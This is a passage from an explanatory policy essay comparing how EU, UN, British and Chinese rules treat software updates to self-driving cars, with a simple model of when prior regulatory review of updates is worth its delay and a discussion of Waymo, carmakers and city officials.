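EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. An approval authority examines the driving system's design, the manufacturer's safety management and test results before the vehicles go on the road. General EU approval law then requires the manufacturer to report any change to the details on file, and the authority decides whether the approval needs an extension. The manufacturer would have to report a change to a cone rule described in the file, but might not have to report a small change to a learned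 model's weights, since the file might not include them.

The UN has also drawn up a regulation for automated driving systems. It combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of cars in use, so it covers driving behaviour more directly than Regulation 156 does.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The car must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations and to the conditions of each authorisation, so it doesn't specify which updates need new approval.

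China requires the most disclosure in advance. A February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the government before carrying them out. Updates to automated driving functions can also require approval, and a manufacturer that uses an update to correct a defect must follow the recall procedure. The government would therefore learn of a new cone rule for a driverless car before it reached the road, although a filing doesn't guarantee that anyone tests how the car behaves.

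### How much delay is prior approval worth?

Prior approval can stop a faulty release before the public encounters it, but requiring approval for every release also delays corrections. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many faults the reviewers catch and how long they take.

Let *c* be the share of faulty releases that reviewers catch, *T* the number of days a company takes to correct a fault once it is on the road, and *D* the number of days that review adds to each correction. Without review, each faulty release causes harm for *T* days. With review, only a share 1 − *c* reach the road, but each then causes harm for *T* + *D* days. Review reduces the total harm if

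(1 − *c*)(*T* + *D*) < *T*

which rearranges to

*c* > *D* / (*T* + *D*)

Suppose *T* is 50 days, as in the earlier fleet example. California's rules give the DMV 30 business days to check whether an application is complete and another 30 to identify deficiencies. If every correction took the full 60 business days, *D* would be about 84 calendar days, and reviewers would have to catch at least 63% of faulty releases to break even. With a five-day review, they would need to catch only 9%.

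Reviewers who only read descriptions of a release would probably catch few faults. Even Waymo's engineers, who had all the data, missed the new prediction method's effect near school buses. An agency could do better by running each release through its own simulated closures that the company hasn't seen. The agency would need a good simulator and staff to maintain it, and the tests would still miss any fault the agency hadn't thought of.

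The formula assumes that cars keep driving as before while a correction is pending. If the company or the regulator keeps them off the affected roads, as Waymo did on freeways in 2026, the delay reduces service instead of safety.

Regulators could also let urgent corrections go out at once and review them afterwards. *D* would then be zero for those corrections, and catching any faults in other releases would be a gain. But companies might label ordinary changes as urgent. Corrections can also cause new faults or fail to work, as the closed-lane entries after Waymo's June update suggest.

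The main parties disagree partly because they bear different burdens. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that California regulators already oversee its cars closely, and it has called for a discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can update. It has a point that a procedure designed for garage repairs and first-class letters suits a robotaxi fleet badly. But the public recall report is often the only detailed account of a fault that outsiders get, which is a good reason to keep treating these fixes as recalls, as Smith recommends.

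The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, asked California to exclude cars sold to private owners from the new rules. The DMV kept them in, and a manufacturer may not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the available safety updates are installed. This prevents an owner from driving for months with a cone rule that the manufacturer has already corrected, but a faulty update would also reach private cars faster.

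City officials want more say because their police and fire crews deal with the cars' mistakes. Baron reports that state senator Dave Cortese objected that local governments can't regulate robotaxis and accused Waymo of expanding with "as little local control as possible". SFMTA's requests were narrower, and the strongest was for regular data on how the cars perform. A regulator could also write Koopman's requested threshold for standing down into a permit.

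Requiring approval before every release would be hard to justify given how slow California's current process is. It would be better for companies to notify the regulator of each release that could affect how cars respond to closures, officers or school buses, and to include test results for those situations. The regulator could review a sample of releases without delaying the rest. It could require prior approval only when a company wants to expand where or under what conditions its cars operate, or to return them to roads where an earlier fix failed.
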